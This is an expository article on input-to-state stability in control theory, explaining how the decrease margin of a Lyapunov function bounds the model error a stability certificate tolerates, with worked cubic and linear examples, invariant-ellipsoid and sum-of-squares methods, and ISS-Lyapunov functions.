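# Input-to-state stability and how much model error a Lyapunov certificate can tolerate

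## Models, Lyapunov functions and what an invariance proof says

In control theory, a system is input-to-state stable if a disturbance of limited size can keep its state only a limited distance from the point where it would otherwise settle, and if that distance shrinks to zero along with the disturbance. Eduardo Sontag introduced the concept in 1989. Engineers use it to analyze the effects of wind, actuator noise and model error, which is the difference between a real system and the equations that describe it.

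That difference matters because the strongest guarantees in control are proofs about equations. An engineer might prove that a drone with a given mass, a given drag coefficient and perfect motors returns to level flight from any tilt below forty degrees. The real drone has a slightly different mass, and its motors lag. Whether the guarantee carries over to it depends on how much model error the proof allows and how far the drone departs from the equations.

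### Systems and models

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that determines what happens next. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular speed. A dynamical system is a rule for how the state changes. In continuous time the rule is a differential equation, ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of x and the function f assigns a velocity to every state. In discrete time it is a step rule, x⁺ = f(x), which gives the next state from the present one. Law, Stuart and Zygalakis (2015) introduce both forms in *Data Assimilation* and link them by showing that recording the solution of a differential equation at intervals of length h gives a step rule. For example, ẋ = −x has solutions x(t) = x(0)e⁻ᵗ, so its step rule is x⁺ = e⁻ʰx. A trajectory is the path the state follows from a given start, and an equilibrium is a state that does not change. If a controller acts on the system,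 its reactions are part of f, so the same notation covers an aircraft with its autopilot on.

The nominal model f̂ is the set of equations used in a proof. It may come from physics, a fit to measurements, or both. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses "nominal model" only for the part known beforehand, and adds a learned part to it. In those terms, f̂ is the sum of both parts.

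### Lyapunov's conditions

Most of these proofs go back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 doctoral thesis on the stability of motion. *Lyapunov Stability*, a set of lecture notes from Lund University, summarizes his idea as follows: if a system dissipates its total energy, it must be stable. The "energy" can be any function with the right shape, even if it has no physical meaning.

Let the target be the state x = 0. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state, zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Its sublevel sets (for each value c, all the states where V is at most c) are bounded, so V cannot stay bounded while the state goes to infinity. V also decreases along every trajectory that has not yet reached the target. By the chain rule, the rate of change of V along a trajectory is V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x), the inner product of the gradient of V with the velocity. We can therefore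 check that V̇(x) < 0 at each state other than the target without solving the differential equation. For a step rule, the corresponding check is V(x⁺) < V(x).

Stanford's *Basic Lyapunov theory* (2009), a set of lecture slides, proves that these conditions make every trajectory converge to the target. V falls and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit ε. If ε were positive, the trajectory would stay forever in the set where V lies between ε and its starting value V(x(0)). That set is closed and bounded and does not contain the target, so V would fall at some minimum rate a > 0 there. After a time longer than V(x(0))/a, V would be negative, which is impossible. So ε = 0 and the state converges to the target.

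A simple example is ẋ = −x with V = x². The gradient is 2x, so V̇ = 2x·(−x) = −2x² = −2V. V decays exponentially, and the sublevel set {V ≤ c} is the interval [−√c, √c].

### Invariant and absorbing sets

A set is invariant if trajectories that start in it never leave. If V̇ < 0 at every state where V = c, then the sublevel set V ≤ c is invariant. Suppose a trajectory starts in this set and leaves it. At the moment of exit V equals c, and just afterwards V takes values above c. But V̇ < 0 at that moment, so V must be below c just afterwards, which is a contradiction.

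The argument restricts V̇ only on the boundary, so V may rise and fall inside the set. This is why invariance is often easier to prove than convergence. If V̇ ≤ 0 throughout the set as well, Mitra (2026) notes in *Stability Verification* that V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0)) ≤ c at all later times. By the same reasoning, every smaller sublevel set is also invariant.

In discrete time, an invariance proof must cover every state in the set, not only those on the boundary, because a state can jump across the boundary without landing on it. For example, under x⁺ = 5x(1 − |x|) on the interval from −1 to 1, both endpoints go to 0, a large decrease in V = x², but x = 0.5 goes to 1.25, outside the interval.

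An absorbing set is a bounded set that every trajectory enters and then never leaves. *Flow-plate interactions*, a 2013 paper on plates in an air flow, uses the standard definition, which also requires that for each bounded set of starting states there is one time after which all their trajectories are inside. For ẋ = −x, every bounded interval around 0 is absorbing, but the target 0 itself is not, because trajectories that start elsewhere approach it without reaching it.

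Law and colleagues give a condition, often checkable by hand, that guarantees an absorbing set. If there are positive numbers α and β with f(x)·x ≤ α − β|x|² at every state, then |x|² eventually drops below 2α/β, so the ball of radius √(2α/β) is absorbing. For ẋ = −x + 1, the condition holds with α = β = ½, which gives a radius of √2, and all trajectories converge to x = 1, inside the ball. The condition does not involve a target. *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity* (Tang, Sapsis and Azizan, 2024) states the corresponding result for a general V. If V grows without limit far away and decreases along trajectories everywhere outside the sublevel set for c, then every trajectory converges to that set. Any slightly larger sublevel set is then absorbing.

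These sets are useful for systems that cannot be forecast far ahead. In a chaotic system, neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially at a rate λ. Tang and colleagues estimate that an initial measurement error e₀ grows past a tolerance ε after a time of roughly ln(ε/e₀)/λ, so a measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about 6.9/λ. Many chaotic systems nonetheless have an absorbing set. *Homoclinic orbits, and self-excited and hidden attractors in a Lorenz-like system* (2015) records one for the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection. Nobody can predict where in the set the state will be at a distant time, but a proof can rule out every state outside it.

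### Four kinds of model error

All of this concerns the model f̂. The real system follows f = f̂ + d, where d is the model error. There are four kinds of error, and each weakens a proof in a different way.

Some model errors are additive and bounded but do not vanish at the target, such as the effect of a steady side wind. If the model is ẋ = −x and the real system is ẋ = −x + 0.1, then the error d is 0.1 everywhere and trajectories settle at 0.1 instead of 0. Even an error of 0.001 would prevent convergence to 0. With errors like these, the most one can hope to prove is convergence to a region around 0.

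Other errors vanish at the target. A pendulum with some friction obeys θ̇ = ω, ω̇ = −sin θ − 0.5ω, where θ is the angle and ω the angular speed. Engineers often replace sin θ by θ to get a linear model, which introduces an error of θ − sin θ, about θ³/6 for small angles. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Perturbation of a linear system* gives the usual smallness condition, that |d|/|x| tends to zero as the state approaches the target. The error doesn't move the equilibrium and has little effect near it, but it matters much more farther away. For example, the real pendulum can balance upside down at θ = π, an equilibrium that the linear model lacks. *Nonlinear Systems*, Hassan Khalil's standard textbook, treats vanishing and nonvanishing perturbations separately for this reason.

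A model can have the correct form of equations but wrong parameter values. If the real system is ẋ = −ax and the model uses a = 1, the error is d = (1 − a)x. This error is zero at the target, but it shrinks only in proportion to x, so moving closer does not help. If a = 0.8, the model correctly predicts that the state converges to the target but gets the speed wrong. If a = −0.1, the real state grows, so the prediction of convergence is wrong at every distance from the target. Other parameters shift the equilibrium, and an error in one of those acts like the side wind.

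The remaining kind of model error is a missing state variable. Stanford's slides include an example with two coupled equations, ẋ₁ = −x₁ + g(x₂) and ẋ₂ = −x₂ + h(x₁), where g and h are at most half the size of their arguments. A modeller unaware of x₂ would leave out g(x₂) and write ẋ₁ = −x₁. Let g(x₂) = x₂/2 and start at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2. The model predicts that x₁ stays at 0, but the real x₁ starts moving at speed 1. The slides prove that the full system is stable using V = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, but V = x₁² rises for a while. The same x₁ can occur with a large error or none, depending on what happened earlier, so the error is not a function of x₁. A drone model that leaves out the motor speeds has this kind of error, because the motors lag.

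### The error as an unknown disturbance

The usual way to handle all four is to ignore the source of the error and replace ẋ = f̂(x) + d(x) with ẋ = f̂(x) + d(t), where d(t) may be any function of time that satisfies |d(t)| ≤ δ, and δ is the error bound. Schoellig and colleagues do the same in discrete time, combining model error and outside disturbances in a single bounded term. The replacement still covers every real case within the bound, because the error along any actual trajectory is a function of time. A conclusion that holds for every d(t) within the bound therefore holds for that trajectory.

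The price is that the conclusion must hold in the worst case and for any timing. The class of allowed disturbances includes one that always pushes in the most harmful direction and reverses the instant another direction becomes worse. A wrong drag coefficient cannot do that; it has one value and keeps it. Results obtained this way are therefore safe but can be pessimistic, sometimes by a lot. (The alternative is to model d as random noise. The guarantees that Schoellig and colleagues list for that case concern averages, and they do not exclude an occasional large excursion.)

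The bound also holds only on a stated region, and outside it the error may be of any size. Sontag's *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* uses the system ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)u, whose state converges to 0 when u = 0 and diverges to infinity when u = 1. Suppose u = 0.1 and the last term is model error. Between −1 and 1 the error is at most 0.2, and trajectories that start there settle near 0.1. At x = 20 the error is about 40, twice the size of the restoring term −x, and every trajectory that starts above roughly 9.9 diverges to infinity.

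The error bound is valid only while the state stays in the region, which is also what we need to prove. The exit argument for sublevel sets avoids this circularity. To leave a sublevel set that lies inside the region, a trajectory would have to cross the set's boundary, where the bound still holds. If V decreases there for every d with |d| ≤ δ, no trajectory can leave, however large the error is farther out.

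### Comparison functions

Once errors are allowed, the natural conclusion is that the state ends up within a certain distance of the target, and that the distance depends on δ. Control theorists express such conclusions with comparison functions, which are classes of functions that specify the shape of a bound without fixing its numbers. *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (2026), which applies them to machine learning, says their main advantage is that one can derive a bound in abstract form and put in concrete functions afterwards.

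A class K function is continuous, starts at zero and strictly increases. It may be bounded, as r/(1 + r) is. A class K∞ function is an unbounded class K function, such as r². A class KL function β(r, t) is a class K function of r for each fixed t, and decreases to zero as t grows for each fixed r. The standard example is β(r, t) = re⁻ᵗ.

Convergence to the target can then be written as |x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) for some β of class KL. Sontag notes in *Stability and Stabilization* that β at t = 0 limits how far the state can move from the target before it converges, and that β goes to zero as t grows, which gives convergence. For ẋ = −x, the bound holds with equality when β(r, t) = re⁻ᵗ. Input-to-state stability adds to β a class K function of the largest disturbance.

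The same functions let us write Lyapunov's conditions on V as α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(|x|), with α₁ and α₂ of class K∞. The lower bound α₁ must grow without limit. The function V = x²/(1 + x²) is positive away from 0 and decreases along solutions of ẋ = −x, but it never reaches 1. Its sublevel set for c = 1 is therefore the whole line, so knowing that the state stays in that set does not bound the state.

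Along the true system, V changes at the rate ∇V·f̂ + ∇V·d. The proof on the nominal model shows that the first term is negative. We know only that |d| ≤ δ on the region considered. For which δ does the proof still hold?

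## How the decrease margin of a Lyapunov function absorbs model error

The term ∇V·d is largest when the error d points along the gradient of V, which is the steepest way uphill. It then equals the length of the gradient times the size of the error. For every error within the bound δ we therefore have

V̇ ≤ ∇V·f̂ + |∇V|δ.

The right-hand side is negative exactly when δ is smaller than the decrease margin m(x) = −∇V·f̂/|∇V|. On the boundary of a sublevel set, ∇V/|∇V| is the unit vector that points straight out of the set, so m(x) is the speed at which the state moves inward under the nominal model. The error can add an outward speed of at most δ. If m(x) exceeds δ everywhere on the boundary V = c, no trajectory can leave the set V ≤ c.

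This test is sharp for the given set. If m(x) < δ at even one boundary state, an error of size δ that points outward there carries the state out of the set. A robustly invariant set must be invariant for every error within the bound, so this set is not robustly invariant, though another set may be.

The margin depends on V only through the shape of its sublevel sets. V² has the same sublevel sets as V, and replacing V by V² multiplies −∇V·f̂ and |∇V| by the same factor, which leaves their ratio, the margin, unchanged. A steeper V therefore does not increase the tolerance. The margin also cannot exceed the nominal model's speed |f̂(x)|, because it is the inward component of the velocity. Since f̂ is zero at the target, the margin shrinks to zero there for every choice of V.

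### Errors that vanish at the target and errors that do not

How much of the stability guarantee holds near the target depends on whether the model error also shrinks there. Suppose V behaves like a squared distance, so that c₁|x|² ≤ V ≤ c₂|x|², ∇V·f̂ ≤ −c₃|x|² and |∇V| ≤ c₄|x| for some positive constants. Then the margin is at least (c₃/c₄)|x|, a bound proportional to the distance from the target.

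*Estabilidad de Sistemas Perturbados*, a chapter of Spanish lecture notes that follows Khalil's textbook, applies this to errors with |d| ≤ γ|x|, the kind a wrong parameter causes. The central inequality becomes V̇ ≤ −(c₃ − c₄γ)|x|², so the real system still converges exponentially to the target if γ < c₃/c₄. For the model ẋ = −x with V = x², both c₃ and c₄ equal 2, so the certificate covers every real system ẋ = −ax with a between 0 and 2. Systems with a ≥ 2 also converge, but the certificate doesn't cover them because an error of the same size and opposite sign would give a ≤ 0, and then the system would not converge. *On robustness, input-to-state stability and backstepping for stochastic differential equations* (2026) proves a counterpart for systems driven by random noise, with |x|ᵖ, p > 1, in place of |x|².

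A model that converges more slowly than exponentially lacks this protection. The Spanish notes use ẋ = −x³, whose margin under V = x² is |x|³. An error of γx is larger than that wherever |x| < √γ, so the target becomes unstable for every γ > 0, and the state settles at √γ or −√γ instead. To do no harm, the error must shrink at least as fast as the margin, as an error of at most γ|x|³ with γ < 1 does.

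An error that does not vanish at the target exceeds the margin nearby, so V can guarantee only an ultimate bound, a distance within which the state stays after the transient has died out. Under the quadratic conditions above, V falls wherever |x| > μ, with μ = c₄δ/c₃. The state may still end up farther away than μ, because the ball of radius μ is usually not a sublevel set of V. Inside the ball, V can be as large as c₂μ², and the sublevel set V ≤ c₂μ² can extend to a distance of μ√(c₂/c₁), which is the ultimate bound.

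Khalil's slides, *Nonlinear Control Lecture # 10 Time Varying and Perturbed Systems*, state this as a lemma in which a number θ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the decrease offsets the error. The rest of the decrease determines how fast the state approaches the target. If the conditions on V hold only within a distance r of the target, the lemma also requires the error bound to satisfy δ < (c₃/c₄)√(c₁/c₂)θr. Otherwise the region where V may rise is too large for the sublevel set around it to fit inside the ball of radius r, and the proof fails.

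If a system converges under every error up to ε|x|, then an error of constant size δ is within that allowance as long as |x| > δ/ε, so the state keeps approaching the target until its distance is some multiple of δ/ε. Grüne's *Input-to-State Stability of Exponentially Stabilized Semilinear Control Systems with Inhomogeneous Perturbations* proves this for a class of feedback systems. It also proves the converse, that a final distance proportional to δ implies tolerance of small proportional errors. Applying one result and then the other does not recover the original constants, because a bound on the largest error ignores that a proportional error shrinks as the state approaches the target.

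### The cubic example

The system ẋ = −x + x³ + d with |d| ≤ δ can be worked out completely. Under the nominal model ẋ = −x + x³, trajectories starting between −1 and 1 converge to 0, the points −1 and 1 are equilibria, and trajectories starting farther out diverge. With V = x², we get ∇V·f̂ = −2x² + 2x⁴ and |∇V| = 2|x|, so the margin is |x| − |x|³.

The interval [−r, r] is invariant for every error within the bound if and only if r − r³ ≥ δ. Under this condition, the largest possible velocity at x = r, which is −r + r³ + δ, is zero or negative, and by symmetry the velocity at −r is never negative. If r − r³ = δ, the worst error can hold the state at r but cannot push it past. If the condition fails, the constant error d = δ gives a positive velocity at r, and the state leaves the interval.

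The curve r − r³ rises from zero at r = 0 to a peak of 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385 at r = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, then falls back to zero at r = 1. For each positive δ below the peak, r − r³ therefore equals δ at two radii. Between them the margin exceeds δ, so V decreases for any error of size at most δ. For δ = 0.2, every trajectory that starts within about 0.879 of the target ends up within about 0.209 of it.

| Error bound δ | Starts within | End within |
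|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| 0.2 | 0.879 | 0.209 |
| 0.3 | 0.786 | 0.339 |
| 0.38 | 0.630 | 0.523 |

For small errors, the final distance is about δ and the loss at the outer edge is about δ/2, much as a linear analysis would predict. The cubic term matters more as δ grows, and at δ ≈ 0.385 the two radii merge at 0.577. Beyond that value, the constant error d = δ makes the velocity positive at every state from −1 upwards, because −x + x³ is never below −0.385 there. Every start in the original basin then moves past 1 and diverges to infinity. No other choice of V could change this, so 0.385 is the system's true tolerance threshold. The guarantee disappears abruptly there, since just below the threshold it still covers every start within 0.577 of the origin.

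The full interval [−1, 1] is invariant under the nominal model, but its margin is zero, so even an arbitrarily small error can destroy its invariance. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) defines a "robust invariance margin" for discrete-time systems and points out that the largest invariant set in a region has a margin of zero. This is to be expected when the dynamics, rather than the edge of the region, limit the set, as they do here. Tolerating model error requires giving up part of the basin, and in this example the inner 58% tolerates the largest error.

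Two radii can also approach each other and merge in higher dimensions. *Koopman-Based Neural Lyapunov Functions for General Attractors* (2022) derives the inequality V̇ ≤ λV + κV² + ω, where λ is negative, ω is the part of the error that does not vanish and κV² is the part that grows with distance. The right-hand side is negative only between its two roots, which exist if ω < λ²/(4κ). Doubling κ therefore halves the constant error that the certificate can absorb.

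In one dimension, the sublevel sets of V = x² are intervals centred on 0, which were good enough. In two or more dimensions the sets can have many shapes, and most of them fit the system badly. In his slides, Khalil analyses the oscillator ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂ + u(t) with |u| ≤ δ, using a V that adds a quadratic form to the energy stored in the spring. The certificate holds for δ < 0.2278 and bounds the final distance from the origin by about 5.98δ. At the threshold this bound is 1.36, which is also the farthest that the set of allowed starting states extends from the origin, so the certificate no longer proves that the state gets any closer.

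The system may tolerate more. The restoring force x₁ − x₁³/3 peaks at 2/3, so a constant u above 2/3 leaves no equilibrium near the target, and every trajectory that starts near the target eventually moves away. The true threshold therefore lies between 0.23 and 0.67, and this V cannot narrow that range further.

### Quadratic certificates for linear models

For a linear model ẋ = Ax the usual certificate is V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive away from 0. To find P, one picks another such matrix Q and solves AᵀP + PA = −Q, which has exactly one solution if A is stable, meaning that every trajectory of ẋ = Ax converges to 0. Under the nominal model V̇ is then −xᵀQx. With an error,

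V̇ = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPd ≤ −λmin(Q)|x|² + 2λmax(P)|x|δ,

where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. V falls wherever |x| > 2λmax(P)δ/λmin(Q). The sublevel sets are ellipsoids, and the smallest one that contains the ball of this radius extends √(λmax(P)/λmin(P)) times as far as the ball.

The system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ has the matrix A = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]]. Each variable decays by itself, but x₂ feeds into x₁ with a factor of 10. With Q = I, the solution of the Lyapunov equation is P = [[0.5, 2.5], [2.5, 25.5]], with eigenvalues of about 25.75 and 0.25. The certificate proves that V decreases wherever ‖x‖ > 51.5δ, and it gives an ultimate bound of about 520δ.

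We can compare this with the actual behaviour because linear systems have an explicit solution. Dashkovskiy, Efimov and Sontag (2011) start from this solution in *Input to State Stability and Allied System Properties*. The solution is e^{At}x(0), the path the nominal model would take, plus the sum of all past errors, each carried forward in time by the same matrix exponential. After the transient, the distance from the target is therefore at most δ times the integral of ‖e^{At}‖ over all t ≥ 0, where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Here ‖e^{At}‖ = e⁻ᵗ(5t + √(25t² + 1)), and the integral is about 10.2.

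This figure is nearly exact, because a constant error of size δ in the worst direction moves the equilibrium by (5 + √26)δ, or about 10.1δ. The true worst case lies between 10.1δ and 10.2δ, and the certificate with Q = I overstates it by a factor of about 50.

Most of the excess comes from states that the system never reaches. This V is steep in the x₂ direction, and an error can make it rise at a state where x₂ is about 51δ, even though x₂ follows ẋ₂ = −x₂ + d₂ and so ends up no larger than δ. The certified bound must still include that state. The level sets of V are ellipses ten times as long as they are wide, with the long axis roughly along x₁, so the bound extends to 520δ in that direction.

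A different P removes nearly all of this. Peregudin and Furtat (2023), in *New Dualities in Linear Systems and Optimal Output Control under Bounded Disturbances*, review the method of invariant ellipsoids, which fixes a rate α > 0 and solves

AS + SAᵀ + αS + (1/α)I = 0

for a matrix S (written here for errors that can act in any direction). The Lyapunov function is V = xᵀS⁻¹x. Along the real system, the equation for S gives V̇ = −αV − |S⁻¹x|²/α + 2(S⁻¹x)·d. The last term is at most |S⁻¹x|²/α + α|d|², because the difference between the two is a square. The terms in S⁻¹x cancel, and what remains is V̇ ≤ −α(V − δ²). So V falls until it reaches δ², and every trajectory approaches the ellipsoid V ≤ δ². Unlike the eigenvalue bound, this argument compares the push and the decrease at the same state, and does not combine the worst case of one with the worst case of the other.

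For the matrix above, α = 0.5 is the best choice, and the ellipsoid extends to about 11δ. This bound is 47 times smaller than the one from Q = I, although the system is the same and V is still quadratic. If the state must stay within a distance of 1 from the target, the certificate with Q = I allows an error bound of 0.0019, while the one with α = 0.5 allows 0.091. The system itself first violates this requirement at some δ between 0.098 and 0.099. An engineer who used only the certificate with Q = I would conclude that the controller needs a model about fifty times as accurate as it really does.

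The gap is smaller for proportional errors. The Spanish notes give the condition γ < λmin(Q)/(2λmax(P)) and state that Q = I maximizes the right-hand side. In the example, this maximum is 0.019, while the smallest constant matrix that stops the system from converging when added to A has size 0.099. The condition is therefore conservative by a factor of about 5 even with the best Q, and that same Q is a very poor choice for bounded errors.

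A Lyapunov certificate also tolerates less model error when the proof uses only the error's size and not its direction. The notes treat ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −4x₁ − 2x₂ + βx₂³, where β ≥ 0 is unknown and the error is d = (0, βx₂³). Bounding the error's effect on V̇ by |∇V||d| gives convergence from within the sublevel set V ≤ c if β < 0.1/c. Using the exact product ∇V·d with the same V raises the limit to β < 0.4/c, because d has no x₁ component.

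In discrete time, if the error ω is added to the next state, V(x⁺) contains a cross term between the nominal step and ω, as before, and also the term ωᵀPω, because the state changes by a finite amount. *Distributed Robust Model Predictive Control for Optimal Consensus of Unknown Multiagent Systems* (2026) uses part of the decrease to bound the cross term, which leaves an inequality of the form V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − a)V(x) + bδ², with a between 0 and 1. The set V ≤ c is then invariant if bδ² ≤ ac.

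### Searching for a better Lyapunov function

Since tolerance depends so much on V, it makes sense to search for the V that tolerates the most model error. For linear models and quadratic V, this search is a semidefinite program, which optimizes a linear function of a matrix's entries while requiring certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. Such problems are convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Boyd and Balakrishnan, in *Control System Analysis and Synthesis via Linear Matrix Inequalities*, report that many control problems take this form, and that when the constraints are several Lyapunov inequalities, solving them takes about as long as solving the same number of Lyapunov equations. *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 1994) is the standard reference.

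The condition for an invariant ellipsoid is linear in S once α is fixed, so we can search over α and solve a semidefinite program for each value. For linear systems, an ellipsoid is invariant under a bounded disturbance if and only if the condition holds for some α ≥ 0, a result that *Safe Robot Navigation in Cluttered Environments using Invariant Ellipsoids* (2020) uses. The remaining gap between 11δ and 10.2δ in the example above therefore exists because the states the system can reach do not fill an ellipse.

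The gap can be larger if the model also has uncertain parameters. In an example from *Robust peak-to-peak gain analysis using integral quadratic constraints* (2022), an older method certifies that the worst-case gain is at most 66.93, while the most harmful combination of parameters and disturbance found in the paper produces a gain of 59.41. The true worst-case gain lies between these, and the paper's own method gives a tighter upper bound.

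The problem becomes harder when the controller is also unknown, because the unknowns then multiply each other and it is no longer convex. *Globally Certified Invariant-Ellipsoid Control from Data* (2026) searches over both the controller and α, and returns a solution with a proven bound on how far it is from the best one. It minimizes a trace, which is the sum of the ellipsoid's squared half-axes. The trace is only an upper estimate of the worst case, so the controller that minimizes it may not have the largest tolerance.

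Semidefinite programs can also handle nonlinear models if f̂ and V are polynomials. We need −V̇ to be positive for every state on the boundary and every allowed error, and checking directly whether a polynomial is ever negative is hard in general. Sum-of-squares programming replaces this with a stronger condition that is easier to check, namely that the polynomial can be written as a sum of squares plus terms that are non-negative wherever the constraints hold. Take the cubic example with δ = 0.2 and the interval [−0.5, 0.5]. On the boundary x² = 0.25, and

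−V̇ = 0.375 − 2xd = 2.5(0.4x − d)² + 2.5(0.04 − d²) + 0.175.

The square is nonnegative, and so is 0.04 − d² when |d| ≤ 0.2. Therefore V̇ ≤ −0.175 on the boundary, and the interval is invariant. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out, without relying on the solver that found it.

*Region of Attraction Estimation Using Union Theorem in Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) uses sum-of-squares optimization to estimate the set of initial states that converge to the target. *Synthesizing Robust Domains of Attraction for State-Constrained Perturbed Polynomial Systems* (2018) includes perturbations. If the Lyapunov function V and the terms that encode the constraints are both unknown, their product appears in the optimization problem. The usual remedy is to fix one while optimizing the other, which finds a valid certificate but not necessarily the best one.

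The problem also grows quickly with the number of states and error components. For a polynomial of degree 6, the matrix has 286 rows for five states and five error components, and 1,771 rows for ten of each. Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, so a search can fail even when V is valid.

One can also look for Lyapunov functions whose sublevel sets have flat sides, which can follow the reachable set more closely than an ellipsoid. *Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems* (2022) does this for systems that switch between several linear models. The search requires V to decrease with some margin, and the paper proves that V remains a Lyapunov function for all perturbations below a threshold proportional to that margin. The engineer can therefore choose the tolerance before the search.

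In principle, a Lyapunov function can prove any error tolerance the system has. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) cites the theorem that a closed set is robustly asymptotically stable for all errors up to δ if and only if it has a δ-robust Lyapunov function, which decreases towards the set under every such error. But the theorem does not bound the complexity of this function, and a search covers only functions of one chosen form, so the system may still tolerate errors up to δ even if the search fails. To prove that it does not, one has to find an error within the bound that drives the state out, as the constant error above 0.385 does in the cubic example.

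## Input-to-state stability

Each certificate in the previous section covers one error bound δ, so a different δ needs a new calculation. Input-to-state stability (ISS) covers every δ with a single function that bounds the final distance from the target for each size of error. *Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization* (Sontag, 1989) introduced ISS for a different problem, factoring the map from a nonlinear system's input to its state.

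### The definition

Let ẋ = f(x, d), where d(t) is the disturbance and f(0, 0) = 0. In the special case ẋ = f̂(x) + d, the disturbance adds directly to the velocity, as model error does. The system is ISS if there are a class KL function β and a class K∞ function γ such that, for every start x₀ and every bounded disturbance, the solution exists at all later times and satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(‖d‖),

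where ‖d‖ is the largest size that d(t) reaches. The same β and γ must work for all starts and all disturbances, including very large ones.

The first term bounds the effect of the initial state and decays to zero as t grows. The second term, the gain, depends on neither the initial state nor time, so γ(δ) is an ultimate bound for every error of size at most δ. This bound shrinks to zero with δ. If d = 0, the second term vanishes and the estimate reduces to global asymptotic stability, so the state converges to the target from every initial state.

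If the disturbance tends to zero, so does the state. We can treat x(T) at any time T as the initial state, so that only the disturbance after T enters the bound. The effect of x(T) decays, so in the limit the state's distance from zero is at most γ of the largest disturbance after T, which tends to zero as T grows.

For the two-variable linear model of the previous section, the explicit solution gives a gain of about 10.2r.

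If the bound |d| ≤ δ holds only within distance R of the target, the estimate still applies to trajectories that start within r₀ of it, provided that β(r₀, 0) + γ(δ) < R. As in the exit argument for sublevel sets, the error would stay within the bound until a trajectory first reached R, so the estimate would put the state closer than R at that moment, a contradiction. If the gain is so large that γ(δ) exceeds R, the estimate guarantees nothing about the real system.

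### Why the gain is nonlinear

Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, derives the definition from linear systems using one principle: whether a system counts as stable should not depend on the coordinates in which we write it. A stable linear system with input u satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ c|x₀|e^{−λt} + c‖u‖

for some positive c and λ. Now write x = T(z) and u = S(v), where T and S are continuous, invertible changes of variables that map zero to zero. They may stretch distances unevenly, but there are class K∞ functions with a₁(|z|) ≤ |T(z)| ≤ a₂(|z|) and |S(v)| ≤ a₃(|v|). In the new variables the estimate becomes

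a₁(|z(t)|) ≤ ce^{−λt}a₂(|z₀|) + ca₃(‖v‖).

We apply a₁⁻¹ to isolate |z(t)|. For any p and q, a₁⁻¹(p + q) is at most a₁⁻¹(2p) + a₁⁻¹(2q), because p + q is at most twice the larger of the two. This bounds |z(t)| by a class KL function of |z₀| and t plus a class K∞ function of ‖v‖, which is the ISS estimate. The class KL function has a special form here, but Sontag notes that every class KL function lies below one of this form, so allowing any class KL function does not make the definition of ISS more general.

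For example, the substitution z = sinh x turns ẋ = −x + d into ż = √(1 + z²)(−arsinh z + d). A constant d = 1 holds z at about 1.2, and d = 10 holds it at about 11,000. The second equation has no linear gain, although both equations describe the same system. Dashkovskiy and colleagues point out that exponential convergence, unlike ISS, can disappear under such a change of coordinates.

Sontag also reports a converse. If the number of state variables is not 4 or 5, every ISS system has coordinates in which the integral of |x|² is at most |x₀|² plus the integral of |u|². The cases 4 and 5 were open when he wrote. Sontag remarks in a lecture that the result has no practical use because nobody can construct the coordinates explicitly. The result still shows that ISS is no looser than the linear property it generalizes.

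### ISS-Lyapunov functions

To prove ISS without solving the equation, we need a function V with α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(|x|), where α₁ and α₂ are of class K∞, and a condition on V̇ that includes the disturbance. The dissipation form of the condition is

V̇ = ∇V·f(x, d) ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|d|),

with α and σ of class K∞. If we think of V as stored energy, the system loses energy at a rate of at least α(|x|), and the disturbance supplies it at a rate of at most σ(|d|). The implication form requires V̇ ≤ −α₃(|x|) only at states with |x| ≥ χ(|d|), where α₃ and χ are of class K. The first form implies the second. Where α(|x|) ≥ 2σ(|d|), half of the loss offsets the supply, which leaves V̇ ≤ −α(|x|)/2, so we can take χ(r) = α⁻¹(2σ(r)).

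The proof that the implication form gives ISS uses the exit argument for sublevel sets. Let δ = ‖d‖ and c = α₂(χ(δ)). If V ≥ c, then α₂(|x|) ≥ V ≥ α₂(χ(δ)), so |x| ≥ χ(δ) and V decreases. The sublevel set V ≤ c is therefore robustly invariant.

Outside this set, |x| is at least α₂⁻¹(V), so V̇ ≤ −α₃(α₂⁻¹(V)). This inequality involves only V, and it keeps V below the solution w(t) of the one-variable equation ẇ = −α₃(α₂⁻¹(w)) that starts at α₂(|x₀|). That solution increases with its starting value and decays to zero, so it is a class KL function of |x₀| and t. At each time V is at most the larger of w(t) and c. Since |x| ≤ α₁⁻¹(V), the state satisfies the ISS estimate with the gain

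γ(δ) = α₁⁻¹(α₂(χ(δ))).

If c₁|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂|x|², this equals χ(δ)√(c₂/c₁). The factor √(c₂/c₁) is the same correction for the shape of the sublevel sets as in the previous section.

Dashkovskiy and colleagues apply the method to ẋ = −x³ + d with V = x²/2, which gives V̇ = −x⁴ + xd. Where |x|³ ≥ 2|d|, xd is at most x⁴/2, so V̇ ≤ −x⁴/2. Both α₁ and α₂ equal r²/2, so they cancel and the gain is γ(δ) = (2δ)^{1/3}.

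The dissipation form gives a sharper result. The inequality xd ≤ x⁴/4 + (3/4)|d|^{4/3} holds for all x and d, and therefore

V̇ ≤ −(3/4)(x⁴ − |d|^{4/3}).

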